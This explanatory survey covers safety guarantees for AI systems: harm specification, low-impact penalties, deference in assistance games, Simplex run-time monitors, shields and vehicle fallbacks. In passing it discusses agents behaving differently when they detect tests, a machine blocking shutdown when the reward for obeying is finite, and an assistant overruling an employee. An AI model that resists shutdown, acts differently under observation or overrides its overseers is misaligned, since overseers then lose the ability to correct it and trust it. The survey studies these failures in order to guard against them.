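If an agent has no clue that it is being tested, it can't behave differently in tests. A perfect clue leaks ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information. To limit *V* to one percentage point, testers must reduce the leakage *L* to 5 × 10⁻⁵ nats, and to limit it to one in a million, they must reach 5 × 10⁻¹³. Nobody knows how to measure leakage that small, so the bound is useful in practice only for modest goals.

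Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that every definition of harm is incomplete. Let *O* be the truth about whether something is harmful and *S* the specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification, and the mutual information *I*(*O*; *S*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's claim is that for an ambiguous concept like harm

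*I*(*O*; *S*) < *H*(*O*)

however good the learning algorithm and however much data it has. The paper is a three-page summary of ongoing work and attributes the inequality to a standard theorem and to the fact that harm is external to the system. The standard theorem only gives "less than or equal to". By definition, the gap between the two sides is the uncertainty about *O* that remains once we know *S*, so the strict inequality holds exactly when the specification leaves something undecided. That is very plausible for harm, but it is the premise of the argument and not a discovery.

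The inequality also doesn't show how large the gap is or on which side the errors fall, which is what matters for safety. Suppose 10% of possible actions are harmful, so that *H*(*O*) is 0.47 bits. A cautious specification forbids 20% of actions, including all the harmful ones. A more precise one forbids only harmful actions but permits 1% of them. Young suggests *I*(*O*; *S*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. The cautious specification scores 57% and the more precise one 98%, even though only the cautious one forbids every harmful action. A specification can therefore be badly incomplete as a definition of harm and still support a guarantee, as long as people can draw a boundary that they are sure encloses everything harmful.

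## Specifying only part of what people want

David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, gives a simple example of a specification that protects people without defining harm. Someone who knows nothing about music can protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, although this also rules out some louder but harmless music. Researchers have proposed several specifications of this kind for AI. All of them shorten the description of what people value, but most still need a world model at least as good as a full specification would need.

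### Specifying the whole car

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) advocates specifying the behaviour of a whole self-driving car rather than that of the camera software that recognises pedestrians. For example, engineers can require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. They can write this rule without mentioning the camera software or defining "pedestrian". A car that obeys it will avoid a person in a wheelchair even if the software fails to recognise them.

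The rule leaves out everything except distance. If the car has to hit either a child or a cardboard box, the rule treats the two collisions alike. The rule is also too strict, because a leaf blowing across the road counts as an object. If the engineers exempt leaves, they need software that recognises leaves, and "leaf" is no easier to define than "pedestrian". They could instead exempt everything below a certain size, which sensors can measure.

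A more serious objection is that the car still acts on what its camera software reports, so a proof that it keeps its distance needs a model of the images as well as the traffic. Seshia and colleagues treat this as a separate challenge. They say that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and that a model that allows too many behaviours would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that runs the camera software inside a simulated car and checks whether the car as a whole breaks the rule. Mistaking a bus for a lorry then doesn't matter unless it leads to a collision. Like other testing, this can find failures but can't prove there are none.

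Specifying the whole system therefore makes it easier to state what people want, but it doesn't reduce the need for a world model. This approach works best when the harm is physical. For a chatbot, "never harms a reader" is no easier to define than the correct behaviour of any of its parts.

### No incentive to influence the world

Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss conditions that would be sufficient but not necessary for safety. One is that the system has no incentive to influence the outside world. For example, developers could ask a system for forecasts, hide some of them at random, and reward accuracy only on the hidden ones. A forecast that nobody reads can't change what happens, so the system can't increase its reward by choosing forecasts for their effects. LawZero has a similar aim for its disinterested predictor.

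This condition requires a less complete model of both the world and people's values. To check it, a verifier has to know how the developers calculate the reward, but not how banks or human bodies work. However, the condition covers only deliberate influence, and an honest forecast that a bank will fail can still start a run on the bank. Supporters can reply that accidents are less likely than plans to end in disaster, which is plausible but doesn't put a bound on the risk. The argument also assumes that training hasn't given the system some other goal.

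### Low impact

A low-impact rule limits side effects in general, so nobody has to list the harmful ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a machine the following reward at each step:

task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is a reference state of the world, *d* measures how far the current state differs from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If a vase stands on a robot's shortest path, the penalty for breaking it outweighs the benefit of saving a second or two, so the robot goes around it. A robot whose task is to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because it can't get the task reward any other way.

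Their measure *d* is roughly the share of all states that the machine could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now. With two vases, each either intact or broken, there are four states. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of ½, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of ¾. A simpler measure checks only whether the machine can still return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty as soon as one vase breaks, so the machine then has no incentive to spare the other.

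The choice of baseline turns out to be difficult.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the machine began | In a restaurant, the machine takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible |
| Inaction | The world if the machine had never acted | The machine earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts it back so that it breaks after all |
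| Stepwise inaction | The world if the machine had skipped only its latest action | The machine goes out shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

In the last case, a designer can extend the penalty to cover delayed effects, but the machine then incurs it on opening the door and cannot reduce it by closing the door. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) therefore recommends comparing the outcome with a world in which the machine did nothing from the start. This gives the machine a reason to close the door, but also a reason to undo its good work. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that under this baseline a machine should reverse its past actions as far as possible, even if reversing them does harm. A surgical robot that had fitted a pacemaker could reduce its penalty by removing it.

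Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. They call the design of safe baselines for such tasks an open problem.

They also raise an objection to the whole approach. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes the future a great deal. If β is high, the machine does nothing, and if β is low, the penalty fails to prevent real damage. People wouldn't mind if a robot slightly changed next month's weather by walking across a field, but they would mind if it caused a hurricane. To distinguish these cases, *d* has to reflect which changes people care about, which the low-impact approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

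Supporters partly answer this by arguing that people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody planned usually makes things worse. This argument is good when applied to a robot in a living room but much weaker in medicine, because nobody arranged the patient's disease and the point of treatment is to change it.

Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of agents built on language models by testing finished systems, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on agents that could do favours for one team at the expense of an absent one. Among favours designed as traps, the share that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%), so part of the improvement came from helping less. These are measured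 rates, not guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes for a penalty of this general type, provided that the cautious baseline action is itself safe.

Specifying low impact requires only a rough model of values, but it requires a very good world model, because the penalty depends on what would have happened if the machine had acted differently, which nobody can observe.

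### Added harm compared with doing nothing

A specification can also ignore harmless changes and limit only the harm that a system adds. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected value of

max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))

where *U*(actual) is how well off the person is after the action and *U*(default) is how well off the same person would have been after some default action, such as doing nothing. The maximum prevents a benefit to one patient from cancelling out an injury to another.

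In their example, half of all patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so treatment 2 has an added harm of 10%. If the specification allows an added harm of at most 5%, treatment 1 passes and treatment 2 fails. Richens and colleagues say that doctors also systematically prefer treatment 1.

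The verdict depends on the default. The table shows the added harm of each option, assuming the two treatments work independently.

| Option | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

If a hospital already uses treatment 2 and takes that as its default, the 5% limit rules out a switch to treatment 1. Under treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and four fifths of them, or 16% of all patients, would have survived under treatment 2. If the default is no treatment, sending everyone home meets the limit, even though treatment 1 would have saved 30 more patients in every hundred.

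Richens and colleagues would choose the default to suit the question, for example a placebo when measuring the harm done by a medicine, and standard care when judging negligence. People with something at stake will still disagree. Beckers and colleagues imagine an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan and, probably, found the tumour. The hospital compares it only with outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system. As with Bob's car, a verifier can't start until someone has settled the dispute.

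Applying the rule also takes more knowledge than applying an ordinary limit on deaths. No patient can both receive a treatment and go without it, so a trial can't measure added harm directly. In the example, a trial would find that 20% of patients die under either treatment and 50% die without treatment. These figures are consistent with an added harm between 0% and 20% for both treatments. To show that the added harm of treatment 1 is below 5%, somebody has to know how it works in the body.

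### Prohibitions and boundaries

Dalrymple's *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, from 2022, is more ambitious. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions.) It starts from a world model that describes possible histories of finite length. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features of these histories, each with a value of zero or less, for which three things are true:

- People can understand the features.
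- We can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable if every feature is near zero.
- Technology that science can attain could, with high probability, bring all of them to zero.

Existential safety means roughly that AI doesn't destroy humanity. Each feature measures some kind of violation, and zero means that there is none.

Dalrymple hopes to find a property *Q* that lies between bare survival and everything people value. Any history that satisfied all the principles people would ideally endorse would also satisfy *Q*, and in any history that satisfied *Q*, AI wouldn't kill everyone. *Q* wouldn't guarantee people a good life, but if it held for a while, they could work out the rest of their values with less danger. Dalrymple thinks it feasible to find rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, though relying on them for decades would be riskier.

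The main candidate for *Q* is respect for the boundaries between agents. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin and a country has borders. One way to express this mathematically is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables *B* that separates an inside *I* from an outside *E*:

*P*(*I*, *E* | *B*) = *P*(*I* | *B*) × *P*(*E* | *B*)

Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. A person's blanket would include the senses, through which the world normally affects them, and the muscles, through which they affect the world. On this reading, a bullet or a virus violates the blanket because it gets inside by another route, but a lie may not, because it comes in through the ears.

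In one version, Dalrymple describes an AI "night watchman" that scores the world by how the worst-off citizen fares. The score is zero if nobody's boundaries have been violated and everyone has a basic share of natural resources, and negative otherwise. Because only the worst case counts, no number of small benefits can make up for a murder.

Such a system would probably not be allowed to cure cancer, because treating a tumour means crossing the patient's own boundary. It could still prevent violence and pandemics, which come from outside, by stopping the attacker or the virus before it reaches anyone. Dalrymple accepts this limitation, since the aim is only to prevent a catastrophe. The specification could allow patients to consent to treatment, but it would then have to define valid consent.

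Critics object that no finite list of prohibitions can ensure survival. Suppose AI systems take over the whole economy, and people gradually lose the ability to run it themselves. If the systems then stop maintaining the farms and power stations, everyone starves, even though no system has crossed anyone's boundary. One reply is that people planned around the systems' promise to support them, so breaking that promise takes something from them and is also a violation. That may be right, but a promise is much harder to define than a physical boundary such as skin. The night watchman's rule about resources would cover this case, but it adds another item to the list, and the critics expect any such list to leave something out.

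A short time limit is probably a better answer. People won't forget how to farm within a few weeks, and the hypothesis is only that safety is highly probable over a finite history. The objection is much stronger against leaving such a system in charge indefinitely.

Another difficulty is that crossing a boundary is sometimes right. Critics give the example of killing Hitler in 1940. A rule that minimised total violations could permit that, but it could also permit sacrificing one innocent person to save two others, and prohibitions usually exist to prevent such trades.

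If the hypothesis is true, people could replace a full account of their values with a short list, but the world model would have to be enormous, because it would need to represent everyone's boundaries and everything that might cross them. A narrow prohibition, such as the one on synthesising listed pathogens, does not require such a large model.

### Machines with a reason to defer

An *assistance game* has two players, a person and a machine, who receive the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward is, so the machine has to learn what the person wants by observing their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check that the machine is provably beneficial to the person.

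An example shows why such a machine might defer. Suppose an AI assistant at an online shop can refund a customer, do nothing, or leave the decision to an employee. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that the employee, if fully informed, would want the refund. A correct refund has a value of 10, a mistaken one has a value of -10, and no refund has a value of 0.

- Paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
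- Doing nothing has a value of 0.
- Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the employee never makes a mistake, because the employee approves the good refunds and blocks the bad ones.

Now suppose the employee makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 40%. In general, if the assistant is more than 50% sure of its proposal, it should defer whenever the employee is less likely to be wrong than it is. An assistant that is 95% sure should defer only if the employee is wrong less than 5% of the time.

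*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves general results of this kind. In the paper, a machine learns a person's utility from a record of their past choices. The person has *bounded rationality*, which here means they make random mistakes, mostly when choosing between options of similar value.

| | Machine is certain what the person wants | Machine is uncertain |
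|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the person's knowledge is worth more than the errors cost |

If asking the person has any drawback, a machine that is certain what the person wants never defers, because deferring is no longer tied with acting. In the shop, an uncertain assistant facing a perfect employee gains 4 by deferring, so it should ask as long as asking reduces the payoff by less than 4. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while machines that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. They conclude that developers should not build assistants that produce only a best guess about what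 people want.

A choice can look like a mistake when it only reflects *incomplete* preferences, where neither option is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. For example, an employee may care about both the shop's money and the customer's goodwill but have no settled view of how to weigh them. If the shop forces a choice, the employee may approve a refund on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person forced to choose between such options looks error-prone to the machine. By the results in the table, a machine that is certain then never defers to that person. Because developers often train chatbots on forced choices between two answers, Benavoli and colleagues consider the present procedure "flawed from the start".

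They propose letting people answer that they can't compare two options, and having the machine learn several utilities at once. They prove that no alternative to deferring to a rational person is then better on every count. This is weaker than proving that deferring is always optimal, because the same may be true of other options the machine has.

They treat an off switch separately, because a finite reward for obeying it may not be enough. If obedience is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, a machine gains by blocking a shutdown that would prevent eleven tasks. They would therefore give the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, so the machine considers its tasks only when choosing between options that obey the instruction equally well. This suits a clear command, but if "do not kill" had the same priority, a machine could never drive a car, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal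 accident.

The machine also defers to people less as it learns about their preferences. This is harmless if what it learns is correct, but if its assumptions about how people choose are wrong, it can become confident in the wrong preferences and stop asking. Tracking uncertainty helps only with the kinds of error that the machine's model allows for.

The machine and the person may also disagree about the facts. Suppose the employee thinks that the returned product works, while the assistant is almost sure that it is broken. Both have the goal of refunding customers whose products are broken. The assistant predicts that the employee will refuse a justified refund, so it calculates that it should pay without asking. If it is wrong about the product, it has overruled the employee in a case where asking would have helped. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differing beliefs undermine their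 guarantees and leave the problem to future work. Developers who use an assistance game therefore don't have to write down people's values, but they need a model of how people make choices, and the guarantee that the machine will defer is only as reliable as the machine's model of the world.

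## Checking assumptions during operation and falling back to a safe state

A world model that is right when a system goes into service can become wrong while the system is running. A *run-time monitor* checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a guarantee still hold. For the vehicle on the track, it could be a rain sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues want their systems to include such monitors and a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, since a car on a motorway may crash if its controller simply switches off.

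### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often combine these parts in the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let people test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components. The main controller performs well but needs no proof, so it can be a neural network. The backup controller is simple enough to verify but may perform poorly. A decision module determines which controller is in control.

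If a neural network drives the vehicle on the track, one cycle goes like this:

1. Sensors measure the vehicle's distance from the line, its speed and the state of the track.
2. The main controller proposes an action, such as accelerating for the next second.
3. The decision module checks whether the assumptions still hold, and whether the backup could still stop the vehicle before the line after that action.
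4. If the proposal passes both checks, the vehicle carries it out. If not, the backup takes over and brakes.
5. Once the assumptions hold again and there is enough room, the decision module can return control to the network.

This approach doesn't require proving anything about the network. If the network proposes to accelerate towards the wall, the proposal fails the check and the backup brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the network's job. A verified controller that only brakes is much easier to build than one that drives.

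The engineers do have to prove two things:

- The monitor detects a violated assumption in time, allowing for the time it takes to measure, decide and switch.
- The backup can reach a safe state, and stay in one, from every state in which the decision module may call on it.

The states from which the backup can do this form its *recoverable region*. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that any safe switching rule depends on how engineers describe this region. The backup takes over too late if their description includes too many states, and repeatedly interrupts the main controller unnecessarily if it includes too few.

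The proof that the backup is safe also can't rely on the assumption that has just failed. If the alarm means that the track is wet, a proof that the backup can stop the vehicle on a dry track doesn't help. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore give the backup its own world model, with weaker assumptions.

### How much time the monitor has

Suppose a box may be lying on the track, and a radar can detect it from 60 metres away. The backup's proof assumes only that the brakes take at least *b* = 4 metres per second off the speed each second. If τ is the delay in seconds between the box coming into range and the brakes starting to work, a vehicle with speed *v* needs a distance of

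*v*τ + *v*²/2*b*

| Speed | Delay of 0.5 seconds | Delay of 1.5 seconds | Delay of 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per second (36 km/h) | 17.5 metres | 27.5 metres | 42.5 metres |
| 20 metres per second (72 km/h) | 60 metres | 80 metres | 110 metres |
| 30 metres per second (108 km/h) | 127.5 metres | 157.5 metres | 202.5 metres |

At 20 metres per second with a delay of half a second, the vehicle stops just in time. If the delay is one second longer, the vehicle covers 30 metres before it starts to brake and hits the box at 46 kilometres an hour. The proof therefore needs an upper limit on the delay, because a single slow detection could cause a collision even if the average delay is short.

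A monitor helps only if an assumption fails with some warning. Suppose measurements show that the track keeps its dry grip for at least ten seconds after rain begins. The rain sensor reacts within two seconds, and the brakes then stop the vehicle from 20 metres per second in another 2.5 seconds, while the grip is still good. With the sensor, the vehicle can come within 25 metres of the line at that speed on a dry day. Without the sensor, it would always have to leave the 50 metres it needs to stop in the wet. But if someone spills oil on the track, the grip disappears at once and no monitor can help. The engineers must either always leave enough room to stop on oil or exclude oil from the guarantee.

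Monitors also miss things. Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual calculation for two redundant components: if each fails at a rate of at most 1/*n* and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². Two components that each fail on one trip in a thousand would then fail together on one trip in a million. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that learned components often have faults in common, and recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor. For example, if 1% of trips are foggy, and each component fails on a tenth of the foggy trips and never otherwise, each fails on one trip in a thousand. But even if they fail independently of each other in fog, they fail together on one trip in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate calculated above.

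### Shields and barrier functions

A *shield* intervenes more gently than a Simplex backup. It lets a proposed action through if the action is safe, and otherwise changes or replaces it before the system carries it out. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, define the permitted actions in a state *s* as

*A*(*s*) = { *a* : *f*(*s*, *a*, ξ) is in the safe set for every possible ξ }

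Here *f* gives the next state, and ξ stands for whatever the system doesn't control, such as the wind or a user's next action. If every safe state has at least one permitted action, the shield can keep the system safe forever. The invariant from the vehicle's proof defines a set of safe states with this property, because full braking is permitted in every state that satisfies the invariant.

A *control barrier function* turns this yes-or-no check into a margin *h*, which is zero or more in every safe state. The shield requires that

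d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

for some positive number α. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never falls below zero. For the vehicle, a natural margin is the distance that would be left over if it braked now, *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*. If the vehicle accelerates at a rate *a*, this margin changes at the rate −*v* − *va*/*b*, so the requirement becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1)

The table shows what the shield permits at 20 metres per second on a dry track, with *b* = 8 and α = 0.5.

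| Distance to the line | Margin | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 75 metres | Gaining up to 7 metres per second each second |
| 65 metres | 40 metres | Holding speed or slowing down |
| 45 metres | 20 metres | Losing at least 4 metres per second each second |
| 25 metres | 0 metres | Full braking only |

Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, so the shield always permits it and the vehicle never runs out of safe actions.

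*Context-dependent Runtime Construction* mentions that shields can cause "chattering", in which a system flips rapidly between corrected and uncorrected actions. Shields also need a lot of computation during operation to check every state the system could reach, so the paper presents Simplex as an alternative for real-time systems with limited computing power.

### Guarantees with an expiry date

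Engineers can also deploy a system for fixed periods, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, so that a guarantee only has to hold for each period. This makes verification easier because the proof has to cover fewer steps.

The specification must require the period to end in a state from which the backup can take over. If the period ends at midnight and the specification only forbids accidents before then, a car can satisfy it while heading for a wall at full speed one second before midnight.

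Renewing the guarantee also requires new information. In the earlier table, a one-in-a-million chance of model error each second gave 92% assurance for a day and almost none for a year. Rerunning the same proof on the same model every morning does not raise the assurance for the year. To raise it, engineers must compare each day's observations with the model and correct it where it was wrong.

### Where a car may drive itself

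For a self-driving car, the limits are mostly on place and on conditions such as the weather and the time of day. Together, these limits make up the car's *operational design domain*. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates readable descriptions of the domain and of the current conditions into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether the conditions lie inside the domain.

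The solver's check is reliable only if the measurements are accurate. If the domain allows up to 5 millimetres of rain an hour and the sensor reads 3 when the true figure is 10, the solver correctly finds that the reading is within the limit, even though the car is outside its domain. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) therefore treats the correct classification of each condition as a separate claim in the safety argument. It also includes claims that the car detects when it has left its domain and that this triggers the fallback. The paper suggests tracking how often the fallback succeeds, which would provide statistical evidence but not a proof.

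Inside the domain, the specification can be a *rulebook*, a set of ranked rules for situations in which a car may have to break one of them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced rulebooks. Each rule gives a possible trajectory a score of zero if the trajectory obeys the rule, and a higher score the more the trajectory violates it. If the ranking is complete, the car compares trajectories on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie, as *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) sets out. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, and the rules are ordered from most important on the left to least important on the right.

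| Trajectory | Hits something | Too close to a pedestrian | Crosses the centre line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 0 | 1 metre | 0 |
| Squeeze past on the inside | 0 | 0.3 metres | 0 | 0 |

The car waits behind the van for 20 minutes. If the designers rank avoiding delay above not crossing the centre line, the car passes the van, but it will also cross the line elsewhere to save a single second. They could instead count only delay beyond two minutes, which would let the car wait briefly and then pass.

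Designers can also leave two rules unranked. If one trajectory does better on the first rule and another does better on the second, neither trajectory ranks above the other, and a verifier would have to accept both. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how people can later add rules and priorities to suit a jurisdiction.

A rulebook can be followed in any situation, because some available trajectory is always at least as good as the others. This is practical on the road, but it weakens the guarantee. A car proven to follow its rulebook could still hit someone if no available trajectory ranked better.

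When the car is outside the scenarios its designers considered, Dalrymple and colleagues would require it to meet only a smaller core specification, which the backup maintains. For example, the car might no longer have to reach its destination or keep up with traffic, but it would still have to avoid collisions and come to a stop. There could be several such levels, each with fewer assumptions and fewer guarantees than the one above.

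### A stopped car is not always a safe car

The usual fallback for a self-driving car is a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The right stop depends on the situation. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, for example, a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road may pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) avoids calling this condition "safe" because the remaining risk may still be unacceptable.

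Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to make such a stop, from sudden ice to interference by passengers. The list includes unforeseen combinations of events, which no monitor can be designed to look for specifically. They also found that regulations barely cover what happens after the stop. Typically a remote operator has to decide whether the cause has gone and whether the car should stay put, rejoin the traffic or move somewhere else. The operator may have incomplete data and little time, and Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are rather likely.

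Standing still can also become unsafe. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that robotaxis idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. A proof that a backup can keep a car in a safe state would have to include the battery in its world model.

### What rests on proof and what on testing

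On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must provide evidence from simulations, track tests, road trials and continued monitoring in use. Meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) explain that the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe. A manufacturer could include a formal proof in its safety case, but the required evidence is empirical.

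The rules are loosest about the fallback. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says they specify when a car must make a minimal risk stop, but not how the car should carry out the stop or what state it should end in. Manufacturers don't have to report a completed stop in an unsafe place, according to SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), so a car that stopped on a railway crossing could count as a success.

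Waymo's robotaxis show how hard it is to cover every condition. The company was expanding them to 15 American cities by August 2026, and they kept meeting situations for which they had no script (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 of them after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). It was the second recall in two months, after one for a flaw that let cars drive through flooded roads (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*). Floods and roadworks are common hazards that any engineer could list, so the difficulty was probably in recognising them or responding correctly.

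The safety argument for a self-driving car therefore combines several kinds of support.

| Claim | What can support it at present |
|---|---|
| The reported conditions lie inside the domain | Proof by a solver |
| The backup can stop the car from its recoverable region | Proof, relative to a model of the car |
| The sensors report the conditions correctly | Testing and road data |
| The description of the domain omits nothing important | Expert judgement, revised after incidents |
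| The car has stopped in an acceptable place | Mostly human judgement |

### Domains with no obvious safe state

A car that stops is usually safer than one that drives on in conditions it can't handle. In other domains, stopping may not help. If an AI system stops giving medical advice, the patient still has the disease. If a trading program stops trading, it still holds whatever it bought, and selling everything at once could push prices down and cause the losses that the fallback was meant to prevent. Even when engineers can easily verify that a backup does nothing, they still have to show that this is safe.

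The monitor is also harder to build, because it needs an explicit list of assumptions to check. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a discussion from the University of York, explains that learned world models are good at prediction but usually don't represent their assumptions and limits explicitly. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety argument also needs to establish how worse visibility or a degraded sensor causes the risk to change. Zou adds that a system must both detect a change and work out what it means for safe operation. This is easy for the vehicle, which needs twice the distance to stop if its brakes are half as strong. But if a patient starts taking a second medicine that was not in the data, there may be nobody who knows how to adjust the first.

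Ramnauth and colleagues tried to apply the methods of robotics to conversation. In their system, a language model proposes a reply and a separate observer scores it against a set of rules before the user sees it. For example, one rule requires a reply to a frustrated user to score at least 0.50 for empathy. A reply that scores 0.47 passes if the designers allow a tolerance of 0.05, but fails if they allow only 0.01. When a reply fails, the model has to try again, and after a limited number of attempts the system can use a prepared reply instead.

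They used versions of this system for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming distressed children in schools. In the therapy project, the most important safe action was often to skip a session, which the robot did if its sensors detected several people and a conversation in progress. In schools, open-ended questions could help a calm child but unsettle an overwhelmed one, so the set of safe actions could shrink within moments. The robot sometimes had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject, which ordinary politeness would forbid. The time the observer takes can also do harm, because a child may experience a late reply as a dismissal.

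Ramnauth and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee. They acknowledge that their system may "fail silently" if it misjudges a person's mood or the social setting, and that their case studies don't show that it outperforms other methods. It would be easy to prove that no reply below a certain score ever reaches the user, but that wouldn't prove that the replies above it are safe. The vehicle's inequality protects it because known laws of motion connect speed and distance to a collision. The same architecture can be used for conversation, but so far without a proof of safety, because no comparable law connects an empathy score to what a child will do next.

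### Harms that appear late, last for ever or go unseen

Ammann wants run-time monitors to check whether new observations are consistent with the mathematical model, as an extra layer of defence. This works well when the monitor can detect a danger before it causes harm, as with rain on the track. In medicine, the monitor may detect the danger only after patients are injured, because the injuries may be the observations that contradict the model.

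For example, suppose a model estimates a drug's risk of serious harm at 1% and the true risk is 3%. A monitor can keep a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 3, the ratio of the two risks, for each harmed patient and by 0.97/0.99 for each unharmed patient. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, for the same reason that the earlier gambler rarely turned one dollar into 20. If the true risk is 3%, the alarm typically takes about 230 patients to sound, about seven of whom are harmed. If both risks are a hundred times smaller, the alarm takes about 23,000 patients, again with about seven harmed.

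These figures assume that harm shows up immediately. If it takes a year to appear and 100 new patients start treatment every day, 36,500 people will have taken the drug before the first case appears. The number exposed is the daily rate multiplied by the delay, just as the vehicle covers a distance of *v*τ before it brakes. In both cases, the remedy is to go more slowly. To expose fewer than 1,000 people in that year, doctors could start at most two patients a day, but then people who would have benefited have to wait.

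Monitoring a cause is often better than monitoring its effects. An overdose of paracetamol may produce few symptoms during the first day, but the antidote works best within about eight hours. A monitor that detects only symptoms will raise the alarm too late, while one that adds up the doses can raise it in time. This works only if somebody knows the cause in advance, so it doesn't help with a new drug whose dangers are unknown.

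A backup cannot repair irreversible harm, and the last state in the recoverable region may be the one just before the harmful action. The system then has to reject the action before taking it, as a shield does, which requires a model that predicts the harm. If nobody can predict an irreversible harm, engineers can only limit how many people are exposed to it at once.

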